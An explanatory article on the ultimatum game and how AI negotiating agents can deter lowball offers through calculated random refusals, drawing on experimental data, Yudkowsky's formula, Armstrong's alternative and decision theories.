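# Deterring lowball offers between AI bargaining agents that cannot see each other's policies

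## The ultimatum game and the problem of lowball offers

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which two players divide a sum of money. The proposer offers a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share offered; otherwise, neither gets anything. There is no second round. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) traces the game to a 1961 work by the economist John Harsanyi. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment with it in 1982. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reviews that experiment and the literature that followed.

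A final offer from one AI agent to another has the same structure as the ultimatum game. If an agent accepts every profitable offer, a counterpart that knows this can offer next to nothing and keep the rest. An agent that refuses some profitable offers gives up money each time, but it may get better offers in return. Whether it does depends on what the counterpart knows about it, and two agents built by different companies may know very little about each other.

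An agent's policy is its full rule for how likely it is to take each action in each situation. A responder's policy is an acceptance curve, which gives the probability that it accepts each possible offer. The fair split is the division an agent uses as its reference point. Two agents may well disagree about it, but in the examples below it means equal shares. A lowball offer gives the responder less than the fair split would.

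### Why $1 is an equilibrium, and why $5 is too

Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer can offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $9. A player's expected payoff is the average of the amounts it might receive, weighted by their probabilities. If a responder accepts $3 offers half the time, a proposer that offers $3 keeps $7 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is $3.50.

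Game theorists usually solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last move. If the proposer offers $1, the responder gets $1 by accepting and $0 by refusing, so a responder that cares only about money and looks only at the present offer accepts. The same is true of every larger offer, so this responder's acceptance curve is flat at 100 percent. Since every offer will succeed and the proposer keeps whatever it does not offer, its best move is to offer $1 and keep $9.

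That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays fixed. It is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard under which neither player could gain by a change from any point in the game, even one that actual play never reaches. Araujo and Uhlig give the general version for a pot of any size. If both players maximize their own payoff and each expects the other to do so, the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts.

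The game has other Nash equilibria besides the $9 and $1 split. Suppose the responder accepts $5 or more and refuses everything below. The proposer then does best by offering $5, because it would get nothing by offering less and would keep less than $5 by offering more. The responder can't gain by changing its policy either, because the proposer is already offering $5 and the rule for smaller offers never applies. Since neither side can improve by changing its own policy, this is also a Nash equilibrium.

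The refusals need not even be certain. Wikipedia's article *Ultimatum game* describes a whole family of such equilibria, in which the responder always accepts fair offers and refuses unfair ones just often enough that they earn the proposer no more than a fair offer would. A responder that accepts $1 half the time leaves the proposer with an expected $4.50 from that offer, which is already worse than $5. (How often is often enough depends on the size of the offer, and a short formula gives the answer.)

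The fair equilibrium fails the stricter standard because a responder that is actually offered $1 loses a dollar by refusing. The threat to refuse costs the responder nothing unless a proposer tests it. A proposer that expects the responder to reconsider at that point will ignore the threat, and the responder will end up taking $1. Refusal therefore protects a responder only if it will really refuse when the time comes and the proposer believes this beforehand.

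### What a low offer earns against people

People do refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), lists acceptance rates and works out what each offer would earn the proposer. The rates come from Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. In the second of their two studies, 306 students at a Californian university each responded to 20 offers from a $10 pot, four at every level from $5 to $1. The students read that the offers came from 20 earlier participants, and that the researchers would pay a random subset of the students according to their decisions.

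The students also took a 17-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well a person resists an intuitive but wrong answer. The acceptance rates for the high scorers, about a third of the sample, are approximate because Yudkowsky read them off a graph.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Acceptance, all students | Proposer expects | Acceptance, high scorers | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
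| $5 | $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | $6 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | $7 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | $8 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | $9 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

The "proposer expects" columns contain the test that matters. Write q for the offer and p(q) for the probability that the responder accepts it. The proposer's expected payoff is then

(10 − q) × p(q)

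and refusals make a lowball offer unprofitable when this product is smaller for the lowball offer than for the fair one. Deterrence is what follows if the proposer knows it: it makes the fair offer because it expects the lowball offer to earn less.

Against the students as a whole, every lowball offer earns the proposer less on average than an equal split. The difference is large for offers of $3 or less. A proposer that offers $1 in the hope of keeping $9 can expect to earn $1.80, well under half of what an equal split brings. A $4 offer would match an equal split if 80 percent of the students accepted it, and 79 percent did, so it earns 6 cents less. Calvillo and Burgeno's figures imply a standard error of about two percentage points on that acceptance rate, or about 12 cents in the proposer's earnings, so the 6-cent difference is too small to conclude that people deter $4 offers.

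The high scorers accept $4 so often that offering it earns the proposer $5.52 on average, more than the equal split. They are therefore soft responders at $4, meaning that they accept lowball offers often enough to make those offers profitable, but they are still firm at $3.

The averages also don't show how individual students differ. An acceptance rate of 45 percent could mean that every student accepts each $3 offer with a probability of about 45 percent, or that 45 percent of the students always take $3 and the others never do. The standard deviation of the students' individual rates would be about 0.25 in the first case and about 0.50 in the second. Calvillo and Burgeno report 0.42, so the smooth curve in the table is mostly a mixture of people with fairly settled and quite different policies. This makes no difference to a proposer who meets one stranger once, but it matters a good deal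 to one who can find out which sort of person is on the other side.

*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) reports acceptance rates of 98 percent for equal splits, 45 percent for 7:3, 17 percent for 8:2 and 11 percent for 9:1. With a $10 pot, the proposer's expected earnings would be $4.90, $3.15, $1.36 and $0.99. The pattern matches Calvillo and Burgeno's second study, with slightly lower acceptance of the smallest offers. But in their first study, 184 students from the same pool each received a single $2 offer, and 54 percent accepted. That was twice the rate in the second study, where $2 offers were mixed with fair ones. The proposer would still have expected less from that offer (8 × 0.54, or about $4.30) than from an equal split, but acceptance evidently depends on how the experimenter presents the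 offers.

Human refusal also varies with the stakes. Calvillo and Burgeno warn that responders refuse hypothetical and small offers more often than real and large ones, and that over 80 percent of their sample were women and nobody was older than 43. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports an internet experiment with 1,250 participants, in which proposers chose between a 5:5 and an 8:2 split of ten units worth one euro each. Some pairs received cash, and others received lottery tickets with the same expected value and a small chance of a €500 prize. After a day to reconsider, responders refused 39 percent of the 8:2 offers in the cash version and 21 percent in the lottery version. By the product test, the 8:2 offer earned proposers €4.85 in the cash version, against €4.93 for the 5:5 offer. In the lottery version it earned €6.36, against €4.95, so refusals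 were no longer frequent enough to deter the unfair offer.

Refusal rates also vary by culture. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, reports that responders usually refuse about half of offers under 30 percent of the pot, but that nearly all Gusii refuse very unfair offers and nearly all Shuar accept them. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half, some apparently to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift.

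Human proposers seem to take the risk of refusal into account. Araujo and Uhlig report from meta-analyses that they offer slightly more than 40 percent on average and that an equal split is the most common offer. Offers from language models vary far more. Responders consider what the proposer could have offered. When the rules prevent the proposer from offering more than $2, responders accept $2 much more often, a finding Yudkowsky cites from Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher. The cap would make no difference if responders simply disliked ending up with less, so their refusals seem to be a response to the proposer's choice.

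### From ten dollars to a price

Real bargainers are rarely handed a sum of money to divide, but a trade can create one, as in Yudkowsky's example of a used car. The only person in town selling a used car values it at $5,000, and the only person looking for one values it at $8,000. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and the $3,000 difference is the gain they have to divide. A price of $6,500 splits it equally. If the buyer will not go above $5,300, a sale at that price gives the seller $300 and the buyer $2,700, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

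The product test applies here too. If the seller accepted at the same rates as the Californian students, the buyer's expected gain would be $2,700 × 0.20 = $540 from the $5,300 offer and $1,500 × 0.96 = $1,440 from an offer of $6,500.

The car sale differs from the laboratory game in ways that Yudkowsky mentions: buyer and seller can make counteroffers, and they may have reputations to protect. The example also depends heavily on there being only one buyer in town. If there were a second, a seller who refused $5,300 would lose a little time rather than the whole gain from the sale. The ultimatum game fits best where the two sides have nobody else to turn to, such as a union and a company in a wage dispute, or where one side has credibly ruled out further concessions.

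AI agents already conduct some of these negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals at scale. Walmart's agents come from the vendor Pactum and bargain over payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). At Maersk, however, a human expert approves the final agreement, and Vodafone's systems are semi-autonomous, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*.

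There is less to report on the consumer side. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes Meta's agent, Muse, offering to phone an internet provider and negotiate a lower bill. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* cites a Financial Times report that the company is now preparing negotiation norms for its agents.

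Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) calls agents that settle binding prices for consumers "not practical yet", though Cognizant is promoting a rule-based alternative. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), Jiaxin Pei, who studies such agents at Stanford, said he would "not at all" trust one with his next car purchase.

### What the proposer knows about the responder

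The product test requires the proposer to know p(q), and so far we have assumed that it does. In practice, its knowledge of the responder's policy can range from complete to none, and it helps to separate three cases.

When the responder's policy is visible, the proposer can read the acceptance curve before it makes an offer. This rarely happens between people, but it can happen between programs if one agent can inspect the other's code or run a copy of it. For every possible offer, the proposer multiplies the share it would keep by the probability of acceptance, then makes the offer with the largest product. A responder that has chosen well how often to refuse each offer therefore gets the fair offer and almost never has to refuse.

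**The policy is partly known.** The proposer knows what kind of responder it may be facing, or has seen a few past decisions, but does not know this responder's curve. Among the students, for example, a proposer that knows it faces a high scorer should offer $4. If it knows only that it faces a student, the two best offers are worth nearly the same to it, $4.80 and $4.74, and a small change in the mix of students would change which is better. A firm responder in this group therefore gets whatever offer is best against the group as a whole.

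When the responder's policy is hidden, the proposer can only guess at it. Two agents from different makers are usually in roughly this situation. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) gives the example of a personal agent booking a hotel room, where the guest has a highest price, the hotel has a lowest one, and neither necessarily wants to disclose its limit. If the hotel did disclose its lowest price, the guest's agent would know how much there is to divide, but still not how often the hotel's agent rejects stingy offers above that price.

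The experiment by Oechssler and colleagues suggests that a responder's policy has little effect on offers when proposers cannot see it. The 8:2 offer earned proposers about €1.40 more than the fair one when the prize was lottery tickets, and slightly less than the fair one when it was cash. Proposers knew which prize they were playing for but had no record of how responders behaved. They made the unfair offer 34.5 percent of the time in the lottery version and 31.3 percent in the cash version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Oechssler and colleagues suggest that proposers may have had no chance to adjust in a single round. Their ignorance helped responders in the lottery version, who were soft enough to make lowball offers profitable but still received mostly fair ones. The same ignorance can hurt a responder that refuses every lowball offer. If the proposer assumes it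 is soft, the responder loses the money each time it refuses and gets no better an opening offer.

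## Refusing unfair offers with a calculated probability

Suppose for now that the proposer can read the responder's acceptance curve, which gives the probability of accepting each offer, before it makes an offer. If the responder accepts a lowball offer too often, the proposer will make that offer. If the responder refuses more often than it needs to deter such offers, it loses money unnecessarily when one arrives anyway, perhaps because the proposer made a mistake or has a different idea of what is fair.

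In probabilistic retaliation, the responder refuses lowball offers with a probability high enough that the proposer expects to gain less from making one than from making a fair offer. Yudkowsky suggests accepting lowball offers as often as this condition allows.

### The acceptance formula

Write k for the amount the proposer keeps if the responder accepts its offer, and F for the amount it would keep under the fair split. The responder always accepts a fair offer, so a fair offer earns the proposer F. If the responder accepts a lowball offer with probability p, that offer earns the proposer k × p on average. The lowball offer is therefore the worse choice when

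k × p < F, which means p < F / k

With $10 and equal shares, F is $5. A proposer that offers $4 keeps $6, so the responder can accept that offer just under five times in six.

It has to be just under. At exactly 5/6 both offers earn the proposer $5, and it has no reason to prefer the fair one. The shortfall also has to grow with k. If every lowball offer earned the proposer $4.99, a proposer that had ruled out the fair offer for some reason would have no reason to offer $4 rather than $1. Yudkowsky meets both requirements with one formula, which he gives as an example:

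p = (F / k)^1.01

The proposer's expected payoff is then F × (F / k)^0.01, which falls slowly as k rises.

| Proposer keeps (k) | Responder gets | Limit (F / k) | Acceptance probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | $4 | 83.3% | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $7 | $3 | 71.4% | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
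| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $9 | $1 | 55.6% | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

To apply the rule to a $4 offer, the responder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below 0.832. It should draw only once per deal. If it drew again for each repeated offer, a patient proposer would repeat the offer until the responder accepted.

The responder bears nearly all the cost of a lowball offer. Compared with an equal split, a $1 offer costs the proposer 3 cents on average and the responder $4.45. The proposer's penalty can be this small because the rule only has to make lowballing unprofitable.

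A margin of 3 cents is very thin, though. A proposer that overestimates the acceptance rate for $1 offers by one percentage point will expect $5.06 and make the offer. The responder can protect itself with a larger exponent. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.01, it accepts a $4 offer 76 percent of the time. The proposer then expects $4.56, which leaves ample room for error, but the responder's expected payoff drops from $3.33 to $3.04.

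People refuse low offers much more often than the formula prescribes, as the Californian students did with offers of $3 and $2. Yudkowsky observes that people behave roughly as if they wanted the proposer to get only as much as it tried to give them, though they are somewhat more forgiving of $4 offers. He suggests that this may be sensible when some other responders accept low offers often enough to tempt proposers to make them.

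### Why not a fixed threshold?

A responder could also accept every offer of $5 or more and refuse everything below. This simpler policy also deters lowball offers, but it can leave both sides with nothing if they disagree slightly about what is fair. In Yudkowsky's example, one agent thinks the responder's fair share is $5 and the other thinks it is $4.99. If both insist, they lose the whole $10 because of a one-cent disagreement.

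Under the formula, if a proposer offers $4.99 to keep $5.01, the responder accepts with 99.8 percent probability. The disagreement costs them about 2 cents combined, on average.

Larger disagreements about what is fair reduce both sides' expected payoffs more. Suppose two agents are splitting $10 and each sincerely believes it deserves $6. The proposer offers $4. The responder thinks the proposer should keep only $4, not $6, so it accepts about two-thirds of the time. The proposer then expects just under $4 and the responder about $2.66. That is a poor result for a $10 pot, but two agents with fixed thresholds would have got nothing.

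An agent also can't gain by exaggerating its fair share, as long as the other side sticks to an equal split. If a responder claims that it deserves $6 and the proposer offers $5, under the rule it accepts only about 80 percent of the time, so it expects about $4, a dollar less than if it had claimed $5. A responder that is too modest can lose the same amount, because a proposer that can see it considers $4 fair may offer only $4.

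### From the prisoner's dilemma to planecrash

Yudkowsky first described the idea in 2013, without any random refusals. His post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its example, two programs that know each other's source code play the prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

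If the two programs, A and B, both defect throughout, they finish with 8 points each, and if both cooperate throughout, they finish with 12 each. Twelve points each lies on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse. But so does 9 for A and 14 for B, which happens if B defects once while A always cooperates. Yudkowsky thinks A should obviously refuse this bargain, even though the alternative is mutual defection. If other agents could read A's code and see that it would accept 9 points, they would never offer it 12.

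It is less obvious what A should do if B simply has a different idea of fairness and isn't trying to exploit anyone. Suppose A thinks 12 points each is fair, while B thinks A should get 11 and B should get 13.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | What B's insistence earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's idea of fair | 12 | 12 | (B does not insist) |
| B's idea of fair | 11 | 13 | One point more than A's idea of fair |
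| Intermediate bargain | 10 | 11 | One point less |
| Mutual defection | 8 | 8 | Four points less |

(The 11 and 13 are only illustrative. Four rounds produce 24 points in total only if both programs always cooperate, and then each gets 12.)

The new idea was the intermediate bargain, which gives A 10 points and B 11. A would get 11 points from the deal it rejects as unfair, but both sides still do better than under mutual defection. B could have had 12 points by accepting A's view, so it has no reason to exaggerate its claim. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain one considers fair. He imagines a descending series of such bargains, such as 100 points each, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98, in which the other side gets fewer points at every step.

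A commenter on the 2013 post added the randomness, proposing that A could agree to the 11 and 13 result with 80 percent probability and defect otherwise. B then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as it would get by accepting A's view of what is fair, and A expects 10.4. A reply suggested leaving B with slightly less than 12, so that B would do worse by insisting. This is already the F / k rule, except that a failed bargain leaves each side with 8 points instead of nothing. Counting from 8, B gains 4 points from the fair result and 5 from the unfair one, so A agrees with probability 4/5.

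Yudkowsky's ultimatum game page applies this to the $10 game, using the formula above. In his serial novel *planecrash*, children learn the same lesson by dividing 12 "jellychips". A child offered a 7:5 split should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. For an 8:4 split, the probability should be below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin.

*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, quotes the passage with the numbers changed to fit $10. The teachers in the story insist that "it's not about retaliating harder", since a low offer could be an honest mistake. The refusals are meant to keep either side from profiting by distorting its estimate of what is fair. When the children play again, they shout less, because a child whose offer is refused knows the refusal wasn't meant as punishment. The scene comes from a novel, so it isn't evidence, but it makes the purpose of the rule clearer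 than the formula does.

### Armstrong's alternative

Random refusals waste an average of $1.68 for every $4 offer. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because of an earlier result by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) argues that if a bargaining system's outcomes always lie on the Pareto boundary and a few other assumptions hold, liars can exploit it in some situations. A system that never rewards dishonesty would therefore sometimes have to leave the boundary, and Yudkowsky aimed to leave it by as little as possible.

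Armstrong thought the two sides could waste less. In a comment on the 2013 post, he proposed that each side state what it considers a fair result for both, and that each then receive what the other considers fair for it. In the prisoner's dilemma example, A gets the 11 points that B thinks A deserves, and B gets the 12 points that A thinks B deserves, compared with 10 for A and 11 for B under Yudkowsky's intermediate bargain.

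Suppose the proposer thinks a 6:4 split of the $10 is fair and the responder thinks 5:5 is. Under Armstrong's method, the proposer gets $5, the responder gets $4, and nobody gets the last dollar. Both do better than under random refusal, where they would expect $4.99 and $3.33, because a refusal destroys both shares while Armstrong's method removes only the extra dollar the proposer claimed. But the method needs a way to throw that dollar away, and the ultimatum game doesn't provide one, since the responder can only accept or refuse the whole offer.

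Under Armstrong's method, an agent's claim affects only what the other side gets, so no agent can raise its own payoff by changing its claim. Another commenter saw this as the flaw, because the proposer gets $5 whether it says the responder deserves $5 or $1 and so has no reason to grant the larger amount. A proposer that makes random errors, or slightly prefers the other side to have less, can name $1 without lowering its own payoff. It could also threaten to name $1 to get something else from the responder.

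The commenter calls agents that break ties against the other side "pirates", and notes that even a tiny penalty for unfairness is enough to deter them. Yudkowsky's rule includes such a penalty, and Armstrong's method is the special case in which it is zero. The commenter expects agents that can fully inspect each other to shrink the penalty toward zero, and thinks agents that trust each other less need a larger one. If so, two bargaining agents from different companies should probably use a wider margin than the 3 cents in the table.

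### When the responder asks for too much

A responder can be greedy too. Suppose it refuses every offer below $9 and the proposer can see this policy. A proposer that only maximizes its own profit will offer $9 and keep $1.

Some greedy policies work less well. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why a responder shouldn't accept each offer with a probability equal to the square of the share it would receive. Against this policy, the proposer does best by offering two thirds of the pot, or $6.67. But the responder accepts that offer only 44 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is $2.96, less than it would get from an equal split. The flat demand for $9 doesn't have this problem.

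Yudkowsky's remedy is for the proposer to apply the rule in reverse, offering the $9 at most about 55 percent of the time. The responder then expects no more than 9 × 0.55 = $4.95, slightly less than it could have had by asking for an equal split. The rest of the time the proposer offers less, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. In general, if the responder demands r and the proposer thinks the responder deserves G, the proposer meets the demand with a probability slightly below G / r. It would meet a demand for $6 about 83 percent of the time.

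The proposer pays for this. It expects 55 cents, when it could have had a dollar by giving in. Yudkowsky recommends paying only if somebody designed the responder to behave this way. A farmer shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the soil will not become more generous in response. A company that builds bargaining agents might. If proposers gave in to every program that demanded $9, developers would have good reason to write such programs. (Why an agent would give up 45 cents to discourage a policy that already exists is the same puzzle as why a responder would refuse $4.)

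### Does the randomness add anything?

Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a published threshold works just as well. If the responder announces that it will refuse anything below half, a calculating proposer offers half. Announcing probabilities of refusal can't get the responder a better offer, and may get it a worse one, because an optimistic proposer might make a low offer in the hope that it will be accepted.

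This is correct about deterrence. A lowball offer costs the proposer the full $5 it could have had against a known threshold, but only a few cents against the formula. The case for randomness depends entirely on the lowball offers that proposers make anyway.

Whether the formula earns a responder more than a threshold does depends on the mix of proposers. Some may offer $4 whatever the responder's policy is, because they consider it fair. A responder with a threshold gets nothing from these proposers, while one that uses the formula expects $3.33 from each. Others may offer $5 to a responder with a threshold but gamble on $4 if it has an 83 percent chance of being accepted. The formula loses the responder an average of $1.67 on each of these. It is therefore the better policy as long as there are fewer than two gamblers for every proposer who considers $4 fair.

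For $1 offers, however, a responder using the formula gains only 55 cents from each honest proposer and loses $4.45 on each gambler, so it needs about eight honest proposers for every gambler to break even. Few agents can sincerely believe that 9:1 is fair in a game like this one. A sensible policy might therefore accept mildly unfair offers most of the time and refuse extreme ones outright. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in the 2013 post, suggesting that an agent might stop making concessions well before total breakdown if the other side's demands become too skewed.

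*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes using the idea at work. Its writer, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told their boss before a performance review how likely they were to stay after each possible rating: 100 percent for the best, 90 percent for an average one, 70 percent for below average and 50 percent after a formal warning plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

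The writer didn't calculate the probabilities from what the boss stood to gain by giving a lower rating, so they weren't guaranteed to deter one. The boss also didn't see the roll. The writer had offered to commit to a random seed in advance by sharing a hash, a short code that would later prove nobody had changed the seed, but the company thought this unnecessary. One commenter warned that in most workplaces the exercise would permanently damage trust.

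### What counts as fair

The formula takes F as an input but doesn't specify how to find it. Yudkowsky concedes that fairness may seem arbitrary here, and that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles in any plausible formal system. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalizes the idea, likewise takes as given a "fair set" for each player, made up of the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

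Yudkowsky's defence is that a shared standard of fairness works like a Schelling point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. When everyone else considers an equal split fair, an agent does best by considering it fair too.

The argument applies equally to an unfair standard. Suppose proposers generally believe that responders deserve only $3 and offer that amount. A responder that considers $5 fair will accept just under 5/7 of the time and average about $2.14. It would get the full $3 if it adopted the proposers' standard. If it openly demands $5, proposers that apply the mirror rule will agree just under 3/5 of the time, so it still averages slightly less than $3. The rule reinforces whatever standard the agents already share, so somebody has to choose that standard on other grounds.

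One candidate is the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain according to what each party adds to it. With two parties, each gets what it could have had alone plus half of what the deal adds. In the $10 game, neither party has anything without a deal, so each gets $5. Real negotiators usually have something to fall back on, which changes the fair split.

### Outside options and unequal stakes

A review of the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related game in which two players each demand part of a resource. Both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible; otherwise, each gets a fallback payoff called the disagreement point. In O'Connor's evolutionary model, equal division is the expected result when the disagreement point is equally bad for both players. She represents differences in power by making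 the disagreement points unequal.

The used car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so the fair price is $6,500 if neither has an alternative. Now suppose the buyer could gain $1,000 by buying a different car elsewhere. A deal with the seller then adds only $2,000 to what the two would have without it. Splitting that addition equally leaves the buyer with $2,000 and the seller with $1,000, at a price of $6,000, so F rises from $1,500 to $2,000.

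The acceptance probability changes too, because a refusal no longer leaves the buyer with nothing. If d is what the proposer gets after a refusal, a lowball offer earns it p × k + (1 − p) × d on average. This is less than F when

p < (F − d) / (k − d)

If the buyer offers $5,300, it would keep $2,700, so the seller can accept just under 59 percent of the time. A seller that didn't know about the other car would still consider $6,500 fair and accept $5,300 just under 56 percent of the time. The acceptance rates are close, but the buyer would expect about $1,940 from offering this seller $5,300 and only $1,500 from offering $6,500, so the seller's refusals would no longer deter lowball offers.

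The 2013 post warns that making a worse deal less attractive does no good if the other side can get the same deal from someone else. If two sellers each accept $5,300 just under 56 percent of the time, a buyer that tries both will succeed about 80 percent of the time and gain about $2,170 on average, more than the $1,500 it would gain by paying $6,500. This is a realistic possibility because software agents can easily contact many sellers.

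Unequal effort also shifts the fair split. In *planecrash*, the children later face a puzzle that sometimes takes one player much more work than the other. Suppose one girl values her effort at three jellychips, her partner values his at one, and the puzzle pays 12. The net gain is 8, so dividing it equally gives her 7 chips and him 5. If he proposes 6 each, he is making a lowball offer, and she should accept it with a probability slightly below 5/6. But he may not know how hard she worked, and she has a reason to exaggerate.

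The formula also assumes that the proposer cares only about its average payoff. A cautious proposer would rather have a certain $5 than an 83 percent chance of $6, so the responder could accept more often and still deter unfair offers. If the proposer values money by its square root, for instance, the limit on accepting a $4 offer rises from 83 to 91 percent. Deterring a proposer that enjoys risk requires more refusals.

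These adjustments all depend on facts that the other side may have reason to misrepresent. *Lying in negotiations* makes the general point that a liar who knows an honest player's preferences can pick its own favourite among all the outcomes the bargaining method allows. Giving up outcomes on the Pareto boundary doesn't prevent this by itself.

Suppose the car buyer has no alternative but claims that the car is worth only $6,000 to it. The total gain from the sale now appears to be $1,000, and $5,500 looks like an equal split. The seller accepts with certainty, and the buyer gains $2,500 instead of $1,500. The seller never uses the acceptance formula because it doesn't recognize the offer as a lowball.

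## Why an agent would carry out a costly refusal

A responder that follows the acceptance formula has to give up money whenever its random draw results in a refusal. Like any threat to refuse, the formula deters lowball offers only if the responder won't reconsider once it is offered $2.

A commitment is anything that makes an agent carry out a refusal that loses it money at that moment. The simplest kind is an instruction from the agent's owner. A company can give its agent a rule for refusing offers and no authority to depart from it, much as customer service staff often cannot change the terms they present. However, the owner may relax the rule when a large sale is about to fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a stronger version, in which an AI delegates to a subagent that must follow instructions the other side can audit.

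An agent may also have a disposition to refuse, as some people do. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* compares a "Kantian" responder, who rejects insulting offers, with a "Hobbesian" one, who wants the benefits of doing so. In a single ultimatum game, the Kantian gets a larger share. The Hobbesian can get similar benefits only if there are enough real Kantians, presumably because proposers then can't safely assume that a refusal is a bluff. Training could give an AI agent a disposition like the Kantian's.

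If an instruction or a disposition makes the agent refuse, the proposer still has to find out about it. Code that the proposer can inspect makes the agent refuse and also lets the proposer see in advance that the agent will.

### Three decision theories

An agent might also refuse $2 simply because of how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky's ultimatum game page compares three theories of rational choice.

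Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Accepting a $1 offer makes the responder $1 richer, so a CDT agent accepts. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that it would be best news to learn it had chosen. Before the offer arrives, a tendency to refuse low offers might be good news, because a proposer that can predict this tendency will offer more. But once the responder has seen the $1 offer, refusing is no longer evidence about the offer's size, so an EDT agent accepts too.

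Logical decision theory (LDT) treats the responder's choice as the output of an algorithm that the proposer may have worked through before making its offer. The responder's answer to a $1 offer then determines whether it gets the dollar, and may also have influenced whether the proposer offered only a dollar. An "updateless" LDT agent considers both effects even after it has seen the offer. It follows the policy that would have been best beforehand, even when that means refusing $2. DiGiovanni counts resolving to decide this way as a commitment in itself.

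| Proposer | Responder | Result when each knows the other's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| LDT | CDT or EDT | The proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts |
| CDT or EDT | Updateless LDT | The proposer offers $9 and the responder accepts |
| LDT | LDT | No formal solution |

In the second case, the proposer simulates the responder facing every offer from $1 to $9 and finds that the responder refuses anything below $9. The responder can find this policy by searching for a proof that some policy earns it $10, then for a proof that some policy earns it $9. LDT can therefore explain a costly refusal, but it doesn't make the agent's demands fair. When two LDT agents meet, each would like the other to take its demand as fixed. Yudkowsky offers the acceptance formula as an informal answer to that problem.

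The argument for refusing also depends on how well the proposer can predict the responder. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people in ultimatum experiments can't read each other's algorithms, so one could still call their refusals irrational. He suggests that they may have a good sense of what agents they are likely to meet, or an instinct that evolved among such agents, but he offers no evidence for either.

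### When the code is visible

If the proposer can read the responder's code, a refusal rule can deter lowball offers the first time the two meet. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes two standard ways for programs to use each other's code. One program can simulate the other, which the paper credits to Oesterheld (2019), or try to prove what the other will do, which it credits to Barasz and colleagues (2014).

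EpsilonGroundedFairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's code to see what the opponent would do against it, and does the same. The occasional unconditional cooperation keeps two copies from simulating each other forever. If ε is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 calls on average.

The ultimatum game is easier because a responder's rule can depend on the offer alone, so the proposer can run that rule without the responder having to simulate anything. If the rule refuses at random, a proposer would need about 1,400 runs to estimate an acceptance rate near 83 percent with a standard error of one percentage point, so it is better off reading the probability directly.

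The responder also has to keep its random draw secret until the offer arrives. Visible code deters lowball offers only if the proposer can see the acceptance probabilities but can't predict the draw. A proposer that could predict the draw would make the lowest offer the responder would accept given that draw. With the acceptance probabilities from Yudkowsky's formula, it would earn $7.72 on average, compared with $5 from a fair offer.

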